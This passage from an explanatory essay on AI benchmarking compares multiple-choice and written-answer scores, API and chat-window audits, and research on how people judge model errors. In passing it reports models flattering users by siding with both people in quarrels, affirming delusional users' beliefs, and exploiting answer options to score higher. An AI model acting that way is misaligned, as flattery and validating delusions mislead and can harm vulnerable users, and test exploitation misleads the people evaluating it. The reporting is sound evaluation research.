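| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 89.6% | 60.7% | Stayed 2nd |
| MedGemma 27B | 86.1% | 48.5% | 5th to 8th |
| Mistral Large 3 | 84.9% | 57.1% | 6th to 5th |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 77.4% | 49.9% | 10th to 7th |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 30.1% | Stayed 12th |

Blind guessing explains about 12 points of the 31-point fall. Models that could write out 50.9 per cent of the answers and guessed the rest would average 63.2 per cent on the multiple-choice version. Eliminating wrong options and using cues probably explain much of the remainder.

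But some of the fall comes from questions that depend on the list of options. Nananukul and Kejriwal kept all the questions, including one that asks for "the true statement" about a particular tooth. Many statements about that tooth are true, and only the list shows which one the examiner had in mind. The 50.9 per cent therefore probably underestimates what the models know.

The rankings are more trustworthy than the averages, since every model answered the same defective questions. The rank correlation between the two formats is 0.91, and the top four models stayed in order. Yet MedGemma 27B, which Google trained for medicine, went from 8.7 points ahead of the general-purpose GPT-OSS 20B on multiple choice to 1.4 points behind on written answers. A hospital comparing only their multiple-choice scores would have seen a clear winner instead of a near tie. The gap between the top two models,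 however, grew from 0.2 points on multiple choice to 5.2 on written answers.

Chatbots with web search also score lower when they aren't given answer options. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on five-option questions about the day's news. In a comparison of 850 paired answers, removing the options lowered scores by 16 to 17 points on average. The best systems lost 11 to 13 points and the weaker ones lost more, which tends to widen the gaps between systems without reversing their ranking.

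In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks and found that stronger models generally gained more from seeing the answer options than weaker ones did. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning, and reasoning models gained even more. Nearly every model still did better with the options after the researchers added the points expected from lucky guesses to its written-answer score.

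The conflict may come from how much the models could reason. Eltahir and colleagues turned reasoning off or down, so their models had little chance to work through the answer options, whereas Raman and colleagues let theirs do so at length. Subtracting a fixed amount from a multiple-choice score won't convert it into a written-answer score, because the difference depends on the model and on how much it reasons.

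### Long answers and the problem of marking them

A computer can mark a multiple-choice test by comparing letters. Marking written answers requires a grader that can recognise the same answer in different words, and current models do this well for short answers.

Chandak and colleagues measured agreement with Scott's π, which discounts the agreement that two graders would reach by luck:

π = (observed agreement − agreement expected by luck) / (1 − agreement expected by luck).

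A π of 1 means perfect agreement, and a π of 0 means agreement no better than chance. If half the marks are "correct", graders would agree 50 per cent of the time by chance, so a π of 0.26 means that they agree 63 per cent of the time, and a π of 0.97 means that they agree 98.5 per cent of the time.

On competition maths, where software can check the answers exactly, a small grading model with access to the official answer reached 0.97. Judging the tested model on a multiple-choice version of the questions reached only 0.26. On MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, the best automated graders agreed with a person about as well as two people agreed with each other. Nananukul and Kejriwal also had an outside expert, a licensed vet, check 50 of their grader's decisions, and the vet agreed with 49.

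These results depend on giving the judge the official answer. When Chandak and colleagues had a much larger model judge the maths without it, π fell to 0.72. In more than 80 per cent of their mistakes on the science and general-knowledge questions, the strongest judges accepted answers that people had marked wrong.

A long answer usually has no official version to compare it with, since two good summaries of the same report may share hardly a sentence. It also makes many claims, and one false claim can spoil it. If each answer contains 20 claims, and each claim independently has a 98 per cent chance of being true, only 67 per cent of answers will be free of errors. The same set of answers can therefore correctly score 98 per cent when graded by claim and 67 per cent when graded by the share of answers without errors.

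The false claim may also be hard to spot. Nananukul and Kejriwal give an example in which two Qwen models explained their answers to the same medical question. Both explanations were fluent, confident and about equally long. They differed on one fact of anatomy, which made one of the answers wrong.

One approach is to check each claim separately. In *FActScore* (2023), Min, Krishna and colleagues split machine-written biographies into short statements and had people check them. Only 58 per cent of ChatGPT's statements passed. An automated checker came within 2 per cent of the human scores, but a checker that is accurate on average can still miss the one error that matters in a particular biography. Biographies are also easier to check than advice, because most of their claims are about dates, places and jobs.

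Another approach is to ask a model which of two answers is better. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 agreed with people's choices more than 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another (*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*). This is stronger evidence that a model can predict preferences than that it can find mistakes, since people can all prefer an answer whose errors none of them noticed.

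Chandak and colleagues accept that their method does not work for translation, summaries or code. They suggest running the code, or giving the grader a detailed list of what a good answer should contain. An expert has to write that list, which is one reason developers still use so many questions with a single short answer.

### When a person asks the question

In the experiments so far, the model received the complete question. In ordinary use, a person decides what to tell the model, reads the reply and decides what to believe. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) tested how this affects accuracy. They asked online workers to answer 396 MMLU questions about maths, physics and moral judgments by chatting with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B.

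The full dataset contains 7,336 conversations, and the main analysis covers 650 workers. Each answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot. Half the workers, chosen at random, had to try each of the nine questions themselves before using the chatbot, while the others could use it immediately. All workers earned ten cents per correct answer. The workers could see the four options, so the experiment changed who used the model but kept the test multiple-choice.

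The models also answered the questions alone. When they had to reply with a single letter, their scores differed from the accuracy of people using them by 21 points on average. When they could answer freely, the average difference was 10 points. The answer format a developer chooses can therefore greatly affect how closely a benchmark score matches users' accuracy, even if the questions and options stay the same.

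The gap between the two models was much smaller when people used them to answer questions. GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 points when the models worked alone and answered freely. People who could go straight to the chatbot did only 9 points better with GPT-4o than with Llama, and those who had tried the question first did 5 points better. A gap one-fifth as large takes roughly 25 times as many questions to detect, so users could easily miss an improvement that is obvious on a benchmark.

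Chang and colleagues then looked at conversations in which the person got the answer wrong although GPT-4o, working alone, had answered that question correctly in all 50 attempts. In these conversations GPT-4o gave the right answer only 36 per cent of the time. It gave no clear answer in 43 per cent and a wrong one in 21 per cent. Most of the failures therefore happened before the person had a correct answer to ignore. In 69 per cent of these conversations, the person's first real message did not closely match the original question, and people often left out information that the model needed. (GPT-4o itself classified the conversations, so these figures may contain some errors.)

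Rewording a question can lower a model's score even when no information is missing. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, rewrote 100 MMLU questions to describe key people and things indirectly, and six models scored 7 points lower on average. This evidence is rather weak, because the sample is small and one model's original score of 29 per cent looks like a marking error.

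Workers also sometimes noticed Llama's mistakes or steered it to a better answer, and on 44 per cent of questions they did better with Llama than Llama did alone. This helps to explain why the gap narrowed, since people lost some of GPT-4o's advantage by asking incomplete questions and made up for some of Llama's weakness by correcting it. Overall, the chatbots helped workers, who corrected 54 per cent of the answers they had first got wrong and changed only 10 per cent of their right answers to wrong ones.

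A study at Oxford had a much worse result. Andrew Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmarks, and his colleagues asked 1,298 people in Britain to imagine themselves in medical scenarios drawn from a set of ten (*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, 2025). Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, any source they liked.

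Given the full scenarios, the models alone named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3 per cent of the time. For people using the same models, the figures were less than 34.5 per cent and less than 44.2 per cent, respectively. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

In the transcripts, people often described only some of their symptoms. The models sometimes misunderstood them, and could give very different advice in response to similar messages. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in nearly the same terms, but one was told to go to hospital and the other to lie down in a dark room. In most conversations, the model mentioned a relevant condition, but it tended to mention others too, and people often failed to pick out the right one.

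The contrast with ChatBench makes sense, because a worker with an exam question can copy everything the model needs word for word from the screen, while a patient has to know that a stiff neck is worth mentioning. But the participants playing patients were healthy people following a script. Someone in real pain might volunteer more, or panic and say less. The models also date from 2024, and a newer one might ask better questions. Even so, a score of 94.9 per cent and the public's judgment that the chatbot is no better than a web search could both be accurate for the same model.

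Experiments with people are expensive, so Chang and colleagues trained a model to imitate their workers. On questions the model had not seen, its results with GPT-4o correlated at 0.63 with those of real people, up from 0.41 before the training. The Oxford team also tried simulated patients, without training them on real conversations, and found that they did not predict how people would fail.

### When multiple choice is good enough

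There are still decent reasons to use multiple choice. A fixed answer key gives the same mark every time, whereas the company behind an automated grader can change or withdraw it. The tests can also be short. In *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reproduced most of the ranking from a bank of 31,554 questions with only 41 well-chosen ones.

They also compared multiple-choice accuracy with Arena's ratings from human votes. The rank correlation across 48 models was 0.866, and it rose to 0.920 when they took account of which wrong options each model favoured. That is high for a test in which the models replied with one letter and no reasoning. But the wider collection of models ranged from 70 million to 235 billion parameters, so the correlation may again be weak evidence about the few best models.

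It is less certain that multiple choice saves money. Chandak and colleagues found that written answers cost no more to test, because models write more when they have options to consider. Nananukul and Kejriwal spent about $61 running the models on multiple-choice questions and about $19 on a somewhat smaller set that required written answers. However, they also spent about $105 on the grader, which included grading for another experiment.

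Multiple choice works best as a substitute for written answers when a model has to reach its answer before it sees the options. Raman and colleagues let models reason about the question alone, then showed them the options and allowed only a single letter in reply. The resulting scores remained a good guide to performance on written answers. The procedure does not work for models that always reason before replying, because they can reason again after seeing the options.

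Multiple choice is a poor substitute for written answers on many tests with pictures. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) compared model rankings with and without answer options on three such tests, using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.67. At 0.09, the two formats agree on about 55 per cent of pairs, when chance alone would give 50 per cent. Video tests have a similar weakness. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026), models kept about half of their multiple-choice accuracy without seeing the video.

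Multiple-choice tests can also miss damage to a model. Developers sometimes prune a model, deleting parts of it to make it cheaper to run. In all four combinations of model and test in *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026), pruning harmed written answers more than multiple-choice ones. A company that checked its pruned model only with multiple choice could therefore release one that can still pick the right answer from a list but often can't write it when a user asks.

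## Audits: the same questions through the API and the chat window

Pruning changes the model itself, but a company can also change only the software around it. This is one reason the API and the chat window can give different answers. Wang and colleagues at Stanford measured how much this matters by sending the same test questions to both at the same time.

### How the Stanford audit worked

The team tested seven systems: GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Thinking in ChatGPT, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and the Fast and Thinking modes of Gemini 3 Flash. Entering questions in a chat window is slow, so they used a shortened version of six general benchmarks, with 858 questions instead of 28,659. They added 200 questions from BBQ, which tests social bias, and 200 from AA-Omniscience, which tests expert knowledge.

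The ninth benchmark, AITA, measures flattery. It uses 100 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Each story has a second version told by the other person, who was in the wrong. A model fails if it tells both people they were right.

The researchers' software typed each prompt into the chat window and sent it through the API within seconds of each other, so that an update between the two could not distort the comparison. It did this five times for each question between March and May 2026. The team turned off memory, used new browser profiles and opened a new conversation for each question. They also turned off web search and other tools in ChatGPT and Claude. This was not possible in Gemini, so they began every Gemini prompt, in both the chat window and the API, with a request not to search.

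The paper contradicts itself on one of these controls. According to an appendix, the team asked the BBQ questions in one long session, so later questions included the earlier conversation. This probably matters little, because accuracy changed by less than a point when the team reran those questions on two systems in separate conversations.

### Lower scores and less consistent answers

All seven systems were more accurate through the API than through the chat window, by an average of 3.4 percentage points. The gap was largest for GPT 5.4 Thinking, at 4.6 points, and smallest for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking, at 1.9.

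| Benchmark | The model's task | API | Chat window | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Answer school science questions | 99.0% | 98.6% | 0.32 |
| GSM8K | Solve school maths problems | 98.7% | 97.0% | 0.07 |
| HellaSwag | Pick the sensible ending to a description | 94.4% | 93.5% | 0.75 |
| MMLU | Answer academic questions | 94.7% | 93.2% | 0.11 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid common misconceptions | 92.0% | 89.1% | 0.96 |
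| WinoGrande | Fill a blank using common sense | 93.8% | 88.5% | 0.50 |
| BBQ | Answer without relying on stereotypes | 93.3% | 91.1% | 0.46 |
| AA-Omniscience | Answer expert factual questions | 49.9% | 46.0% | 0.96 |
| AITA | Avoid siding with both people in a quarrel | 79.1% | 67.2% | 0.50 |

AITA has a large effect on the average. Without it, the gap would be about 2.3 points.

Some individual systems lost far more. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 72.6 to 44.2 per cent on AITA, and GPT 5.4 Thinking fell from 94 to 75 per cent on WinoGrande. But GPT 5.3 Instant scored higher in the chat window on two benchmarks, by 3.0 points on HellaSwag and 2.5 points on BBQ.

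The 19-point drop on WinoGrande is less reliable than it looks. Its standard error across the five runs is 4.9 points, so the gap had a standard deviation of about 11 points between runs, compared with about 3 from chance alone. Something probably made whole runs go badly, such as a temporary fault or an account that received a weaker setup. If so, some people using ChatGPT that day had a much worse model than others.

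The chat window was also less consistent. Two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 96.9 per cent of the time through the API and 94.8 per cent in the chat window. For GPT 5.4 Thinking, the figures were 96.5 and 90.9 per cent, so if two people gave it the same test question in the chat window, one would get a right answer and the other a wrong one about 9 per cent of the time.

Wang and colleagues compare the loss from switching to the chat window with the loss from going back a model version. This is a little misleading, because through the API the newer model, GPT 5.4 with its reasoning turned off, did worse than GPT 5.3 Instant on eight of the nine benchmarks. The average difference of 4.5 points between them ignores which model scored higher. The comparison therefore shows that the gap between the API and the chat window is large, but not that it resembles a downgrade.

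### Why the rankings changed

The last column of the table gives the correlation between the seven systems' ranking through the API and their ranking in the chat window. It averages 0.52, so the API ranking is only a rough guide to the chat window ranking.

Suppose that system 1 leads system 2 by L points through the API, and that they lose g₁ and g₂ points in the chat window. The lead becomes

L − (g₁ − g₂).

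The order reverses if the first system's loss exceeds the second's by more than L, the first system's lead. When scores are close, a small difference in losses is enough.

On MMLU, where all the scores were between about 92 and 96 per cent, GPT 5.4 Thinking lost 4 points in the chat window and dropped from second place to sixth. On AA-Omniscience, where scores ranged from about 12 to 63 per cent, Gemini 3 Flash Fast lost nearly 10 points but dropped only from second to third. Rankings can still change when scores are widely spread, as they were on AITA, where the losses varied so much that the correlation between API and chat window results was only 0.50.

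Some of the changes in the MMLU rankings must be noise, since two rounds of testing through the API would also rank models with such close scores differently. But a few reversals involved larger gaps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Haiku 4.5 by 5.1 points on WinoGrande through the API and trailed it by 0.7 in the chat window.

### Can API settings reproduce the chat window?

One possible cause of the gap is the chat product's hidden instructions, called a system prompt. Wang and colleagues added publicly circulating versions of these instructions to their API requests for five of the systems. Agreement between runs fell from 97.2 to 95.4 per cent, close to the chat window's level.

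The accuracy gap did not close. Across 45 combinations of system and benchmark, the paper's table implies an average gap, regardless of direction, of 3.8 points without the instructions and 4.2 with them. (The text gives 6.5 and 6.4, which don't match the table but lead to the same conclusion.)

Some of the effects behind this average were large. The instructions lowered GPT 5.4 Thinking's AITA score from 84.8 to 73.4 per cent, near the 75.6 per cent it got in the chat window. But they also lowered GPT 5.3 Instant's HellaSwag score from 88.3 to 63.0 per cent, further from the 91.3 per cent it got in the chat window. The circulating texts may be incomplete or out of date, so the real instructions could explain more of the gap than this experiment suggests.

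Changing the temperature and a related sampling setting made no significant difference to accuracy, and changing how much the models reasoned had a significant effect in only one of eight tests. But the researchers tried these settings only on BBQ and HellaSwag, and the largest gaps were on other benchmarks. They also found that GPT 5.4 still scored 85.4 per cent on WinoGrande through the API with reasoning turned off completely, so a lack of reasoning alone is unlikely to explain the score of 75 per cent in the chat window.

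The main limitation is that nobody outside the companies can confirm that the API and the chat window used the same model. The researchers matched the models as closely as they could from names and documentation. They also used only one subscription tier per company and asked standard test questions. Each ARC prompt contained 25 worked examples before the question, which hardly any user would type.

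A benchmark score is therefore stronger evidence about the interface the tester used than about other interfaces to the same model. A score of 94 per cent through the API is good evidence of what a programmer will get from the API with the same settings, but weaker evidence of what a user will get from ChatGPT.

### Search, style and moderation

The Stanford team turned web search off, but many people leave it on. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.3 Instant on 401 questions about bias and safety through both the API and the chat window, with and without search. Search lowered accuracy by up to 8 points, and on one of the two benchmarks it reversed whether the API or the chat window scored higher. The model answered up to 21 per cent of prompts inconsistently over three runs.

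Encarnación and colleagues found that, without search, ChatGPT was slightly less accurate on BBQ in the chat window than through the API. The Stanford team found the same model more accurate in the chat window. The two teams used different samples of questions, and the Stanford team used accounts logged in on a business plan, while Encarnación and colleagues used ChatGPT logged out. "The chat window" may therefore be too broad a description of what a team tested.

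Answers from the chat window and the API can differ more in style than in content, so a test of medical knowledge could easily miss a difference that readers would notice. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, sent 50 patients' questions to ChatGPT and the API. With GPT-5.3, ChatGPT's answers averaged 377 words and the API's 268, and 37 per cent of ChatGPT's contained emojis, compared with 1 per cent of the API's. The medical content differed much less. Two answers from the same route shared about 65 per cent of the medical concepts they added, and two from different routes shared about 62 per cent.

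Some of these differences reversed with the next model. For GPT-5.3, 76 per cent of answers in ChatGPT included a request for more information, compared with 54 per cent through the API. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 52 per cent in ChatGPT and 77 per cent through the API. Testers therefore cannot measure the effect of the chat window once and apply the same correction to later models.

The evidence on moderation is weaker. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent 100 sensitive statements to ChatGPT and Gemini and concluded that the chat windows were more restrictive than the APIs. One AI judge rated ChatGPT's chat window more restrictive than its API for 78 statements and less restrictive for 5. Another counted 18 and 13, and the human judges, two of the researchers, counted 3 and 1. The judges agreed on the direction, but people might hardly notice the difference.

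*Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) reports that seven models gave less hostile answers to psychological questionnaires through the API than through the chat window. It is unclear whether a model's answers to such questionnaires predict how it treats users.

### Long conversations and memory

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested how ChatGPT responds to a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Another model played the user in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Two research assistants scored each reply for harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and for helpful behaviour, such as suggesting the user seek help.

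| Model and route | Harmful behaviour per turn | Helpful behaviour per turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, API | 12.70 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o, chat window | 7.40 | 2.39 |
| GPT-5, API | 1.95 | 5.05 |
| GPT-5, chat window | 2.26 | 3.22 |

Testing through the API overstated the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Harmful behaviour fell by a factor of 6.5 through the API and 3.3 in the chat window. Each row covers only 14 conversations and the assistants often disagreed, so the exact ratios are uncertain. The difference in harmful behaviour between the two GPT-5 rows could well be due to chance.

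Kirgis and colleagues also compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5's API with another project's tests from August, soon after the launch. In August, harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour, but by October helpful behaviour was far more common. The API name they used points to whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT currently uses, so OpenAI could change the model without changing the name. A launch-week score may therefore not describe the model people use two months later, even through the same API.

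Most audits turn memory off, but many users have it on. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 800 users paste set questions into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93 per cent of the time through the API and 35 per cent of the time in users' accounts. Answers to two MMLU questions also varied more in users' accounts than through the API. The researchers deliberately chose questions that the models already answered inconsistently, so the results show that answers can vary between accounts but not how often they do.

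### How much would a new user notice?

Averaged over the nine benchmarks, the Stanford team's systems scored 88.3 per cent through the API and 84.9 per cent in the chat window. At those rates, a user who tries five prompts has a 46 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure through the API and a 56 per cent chance in the chat window. About one more user in ten would therefore see a failure in the chat window, which matters but is too small a difference to explain a public backlash by itself.

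Most users have also never tried the API. They compare a new model with the old one in the same chat window, so a constant gap between API and chat scores would make both models look worse without changing the improvement. If the gap is larger for the new model, users see a smaller improvement. GPT 5.4 Thinking beat GPT 5.3 Instant by an average of 3.7 points through the API, but by only 0.8 in the chat window. Without the erratic WinoGrande result, the figures are 4.3 and 2.4. A user could reasonably find such an upgrade less impressive than its published scores suggested.

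A lower score doesn't have to produce a worse impression, either. On AITA, Claude Haiku 4.5 sided with both people in 27 per cent of quarrels through the API and 56 per cent in the chat window. A user who describes only one side of a quarrel can't see that the model would also side with the other person, and may enjoy hearing that they were right.

The clearest case of a product damaging a model's reputation is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In March and April 2026, users complained that it had become less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes to the product and found that the API was unaffected. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to keep answers short.

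The instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing. When Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, one of them showed a drop of 3 per cent, about the size of the average gap in the Stanford audit. The bug was harder to find. It affected only sessions that a user had left idle for more than an hour. From then on, Claude kept losing the reasoning behind its earlier choices. A benchmark that runs each question in a fresh conversation could not have triggered the bug.

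## Experiments on how people weigh errors, order and style

Anyone who tries a new model has to judge from a few answers how well it will do other work, as programmers did when they saw Claude Code lose track of its reasoning. Psychologists and economists study these judgments in experiments, where they can choose which errors people see and compare people's opinion of a system with its real accuracy.

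### Losing faith after an error

The best-known experiments predate modern chatbots. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to act as business school admissions officers and predict how well past students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same application data. Some participants first saw how 15 of the model's predictions had turned out, some saw the results of 15 of their own, some saw both, and a control group saw neither. All of them then chose whether to bet on the model's predictions or their own for ten more students, at a dollar for each close prediction. They made their own predictions whichever they chose.

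The model's average error was 22 percentiles, compared with 27 for the participants. But people who had seen its predictions were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it beat them. The result was the same when the choice was between the model and another participant, and when the task was to predict how US states ranked by number of airline passengers, where the model made about half as much error as people did.

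Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. In all four studies that tested this, seeing the model's results lowered confidence in the model, but seeing a person's results significantly lowered confidence in that person in only one.

Some of this loss of confidence was justified. The control group in the admissions study thought the model would come within five percentiles of the right answer 46.5 per cent of the time, but judging by the bonuses, it did so only about 18 per cent of the time. People who had watched the model guessed 28.2 per cent, which was still too high but much closer. In the largest airline study, the control group expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to rank 17 right themselves. People who had seen the model's results expected it to get 15 right,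 and people who had seen their own results expected to get 8. The true figures were 6 for the model and 2 for people. By this measure, people learned about as much from their own errors as from the model's.

The clearer mistake was in how people bet. Participants in the admissions experiment who had seen both sets of predictions rated the model as slightly more accurate than themselves (36.7 per cent against 31.6), but were among the least likely to bet on it. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human also bet on the human. Seeing errors therefore reduced people's willingness to bet on the model by more than their own estimates of its accuracy can explain.

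### Later tests of algorithm aversion

Later research has produced mixed results. In a conference poster, Sun (2020) again found that people avoided an algorithm after seeing it err, but trust recovered when both the algorithm and the participants could learn from their errors. Other experiments found no aversion. In one, people choosing between a human and an algorithm to invest their money looked mainly at the returns. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants initially trusted the AI too much.

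One explanation is that the kind of error matters. *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, by Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, defines a blatant mistake as one that even people with limited expertise confidently recognise. Two of its four experiments compared blatant mistakes with mistakes that were equally wrong but harder to spot. The blatant ones put people off more, whether they came from a statistical model estimating quantities or a language model solving reasoning problems. Participants avoided another person after a blatant mistake in much the same way, so the effect can be explained without a special prejudice against machines.

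However, Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) found in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* that people judged an algorithm more harshly than a person for the same error. They told 594 people about a college admissions test in which either an officer or an algorithm failed to identify 16 of 30 students who would not graduate. Participants rated how serious and worrying this was on a six-point scale. When the story presented human officers as the normal way to make such decisions, the algorithm's errors scored 5.01 and the officer's 4.23. When it presented algorithms as normal, the scores were 4.91 and 4.60, so the gap shrank by more than half.

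People may therefore be harder on whatever is new. If this also applies to AI models, GPT-5's mistakes would have seemed worse than GPT-4o's because people were used to GPT-4o. This is only a guess, since Tariq and colleagues compared algorithms with people, not new models with old ones.

### What one answer suggests about the next

A mistake matters more if it seems to predict other mistakes. Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 examples of people reacting to a single answer, across 79 kinds of task, and trained a small language model to predict these reactions. The model estimated that a wrong answer had a 46 per cent chance of changing what someone expected on another question, compared with 32 per cent for a right answer.

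It can be rational to weigh failures more heavily than successes. Suppose a user thinks a new model succeeds either 95 per cent or 80 per cent of the time. Each success multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, while each failure divides them by 0.20/0.05, or 4. It therefore takes about eight successes to offset one failure.

People can still be wrong about which tasks go together. Vafa and colleagues give examples from Llama 2 70B, an older Meta model. People who saw it correctly calculate an economic quantity became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic question wrong. It also kept track of the positions of players in a football match, then failed on a question with nearly the same wording.

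To measure how well people's expectations fitted each model, Vafa and colleagues used the score

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where b is a person's estimate of the chance that an answer will be right, and y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A larger α gives more weight to doubting wrong answers. At α = 1, which describes someone who will use a model if it is more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 had the best average of eight models, 0.569. At α = 99, which describes someone who needs to be 99 per cent sure, it came last with 0.379.

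The paper's warning that capable models can make people overconfident is based on that second result, which is rather fragile because the best score at α = 99 was only 0.392. The comparison also relied on 500 sampled pairs of questions and on predicted beliefs, not the beliefs of people who had used these eight models.

### A miscounted letter and an olympiad problem

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, proposed that such errors come from "human projection", the assumption that tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for AI. People therefore take a failure on an easy task as strong evidence of low ability, and a success on a hard task as strong evidence of high ability.

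They tested this with 414 multiple-choice maths problems from an international school test. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, answered 82 per cent correctly, against 67 per cent for people, and its success was unrelated to how hard people found each problem. But the 911 participants who predicted its results expected it to do worse on problems that people found harder. This effect was about half as strong as among the 222 participants who predicted another person's results. After seeing ChatGPT fail, participants lowered their expectations more if the problem was easy for humans.

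An example with invented numbers shows how a miscounted letter can outweigh a solved olympiad problem.

| | Chance of solving the olympiad problem | Chance of miscounting the letters |
|---|---|---|
| Able person | 30% | 1% |
| Less able person | 2% | 20% |
| Strong model | 30% | 30% |
| Weaker model | 2% | 40% |

Suppose we start with even odds that a person is able, and they solve the problem but miscount the letters. The solved problem multiplies the odds by 30/2 = 15, and the miscount multiplies them by 1/20. The odds are now 0.75, or a 43 per cent chance that the person is able. For a model, the solved problem also multiplies the odds by 15, but the miscount multiplies them by 30/40, because strong models often make this mistake too. The odds are then 11.25, or a 92 per cent chance that the model is strong.

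A user who reasons about the model as if it were a person will therefore reach the wrong conclusion from the same two answers. But the calculation is about general ability, and users often care about something narrower. For someone who wants a model to check serial numbers or count the words in an essay, the miscounted letter is more relevant than the olympiad problem.

### Are easy questions safe?

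How hard a question is for people gives some indication of whether a model can answer it. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models from three families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as editing a timetable. They rated each question's difficulty using people's estimates of how likely an average person was to fail it. In nearly every case, the models did worse as this rating rose.

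This seems to contradict Dreyfuss and Raux, but difficulty can predict performance over a wide range of questions even if it predicts little within a narrow one. Zhou and colleagues' sums used numbers of one to 100 digits, while the school test was meant for children and probably covered a much narrower range of difficulty.

The models were still unreliable on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. After allowing for guessing on the science test, Zhou and colleagues found that no model in Meta's LLaMA family answered 60 per cent of the easiest questions correctly. They found almost no level of difficulty at which a user could safely stop checking the answers.

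The newest models in those tests date from 2023, and a model from 2026 should make far fewer of these mistakes. In a later document, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of examples of the same problems in newer systems, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These anecdotes don't show how common the problems were, and those models are now old too.

Recent research still finds uneven performance, which many people call jagged intelligence. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026), neural networks predicted almost perfectly on ordinary inputs for one task but failed on inputs that the researchers designed to be difficult. *Beyond accuracy* tested 12 models as tools for medical assessment. Several made no mistakes whenever they finished the task but failed completely on at least one of three runs, so someone who tried such a model once could have thought it was excellent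 or useless. Peter Gostev's nonsense questions also suggest that recent models can miss things that seem obvious to people, although he chose the questions to catch the models out.

### Do early errors count for more?

A careful judge should rate a model the same regardless of the order of its answers, as long as the model stays the same, because one failure and nine successes are the same evidence whether the failure comes first or last.

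Real users don't seem to weigh early and late results equally. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020) describes an earlier experiment by the same team, in which good and bad first impressions affected how far people relied on a system and how they thought it worked. An early error could also do more damage because people can stop using the model. Suppose a model succeeds on 90 per cent of prompts, and users give up if it fails on either of their first two. Then 19 per cent of users leave having seen it succeed half the time or never. If the others try ten prompts each in total, they see it succeed 92 per cent of the time on average.

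Trust can recover among people who keep using an AI. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports that people trusted an AI less after relying on it in a case where they would have done better alone. Their own performance then suffered because they made less use of good advice. But their trust rose over a longer series of mostly accurate predictions. These analyses were exploratory, so they are weaker evidence than a planned test.

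Trust can recover even while errors continue. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), people watched or used robots designed to help with physical care. Their ratings of a bathing robot fell when it began to make deliberate errors, then returned almost to their original level, although it kept making them. The researchers could not explain the recovery. People may have got used to the errors or decided they were harmless. They may not come to overlook a chatbot's wrong answers in the same way.

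### How style can hide mistakes

In the experiments described so far, the people judging knew when an answer was wrong. People trying a chatbot often don't know, so they have to judge the answer by how it reads.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied how assertive and complex a model's answers were. People preferred the more assertive answers, and assertiveness also distorted their judgments of whether an answer contained errors. They gave too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistency in their overall preference scores. The study's models are long out of date, but its findings are about human readers, who have probably changed less.

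When Zhou and colleagues asked people to mark models' answers, they often accepted wrong answers as correct, even on questions they recognised as difficult. People were reliable only on easy sums and on a wider range of anagrams, where checking an answer is simple. Older base models often replied with something that was obviously not an answer. Later chat-tuned models instead gave plausible wrong answers, which are much harder to notice.

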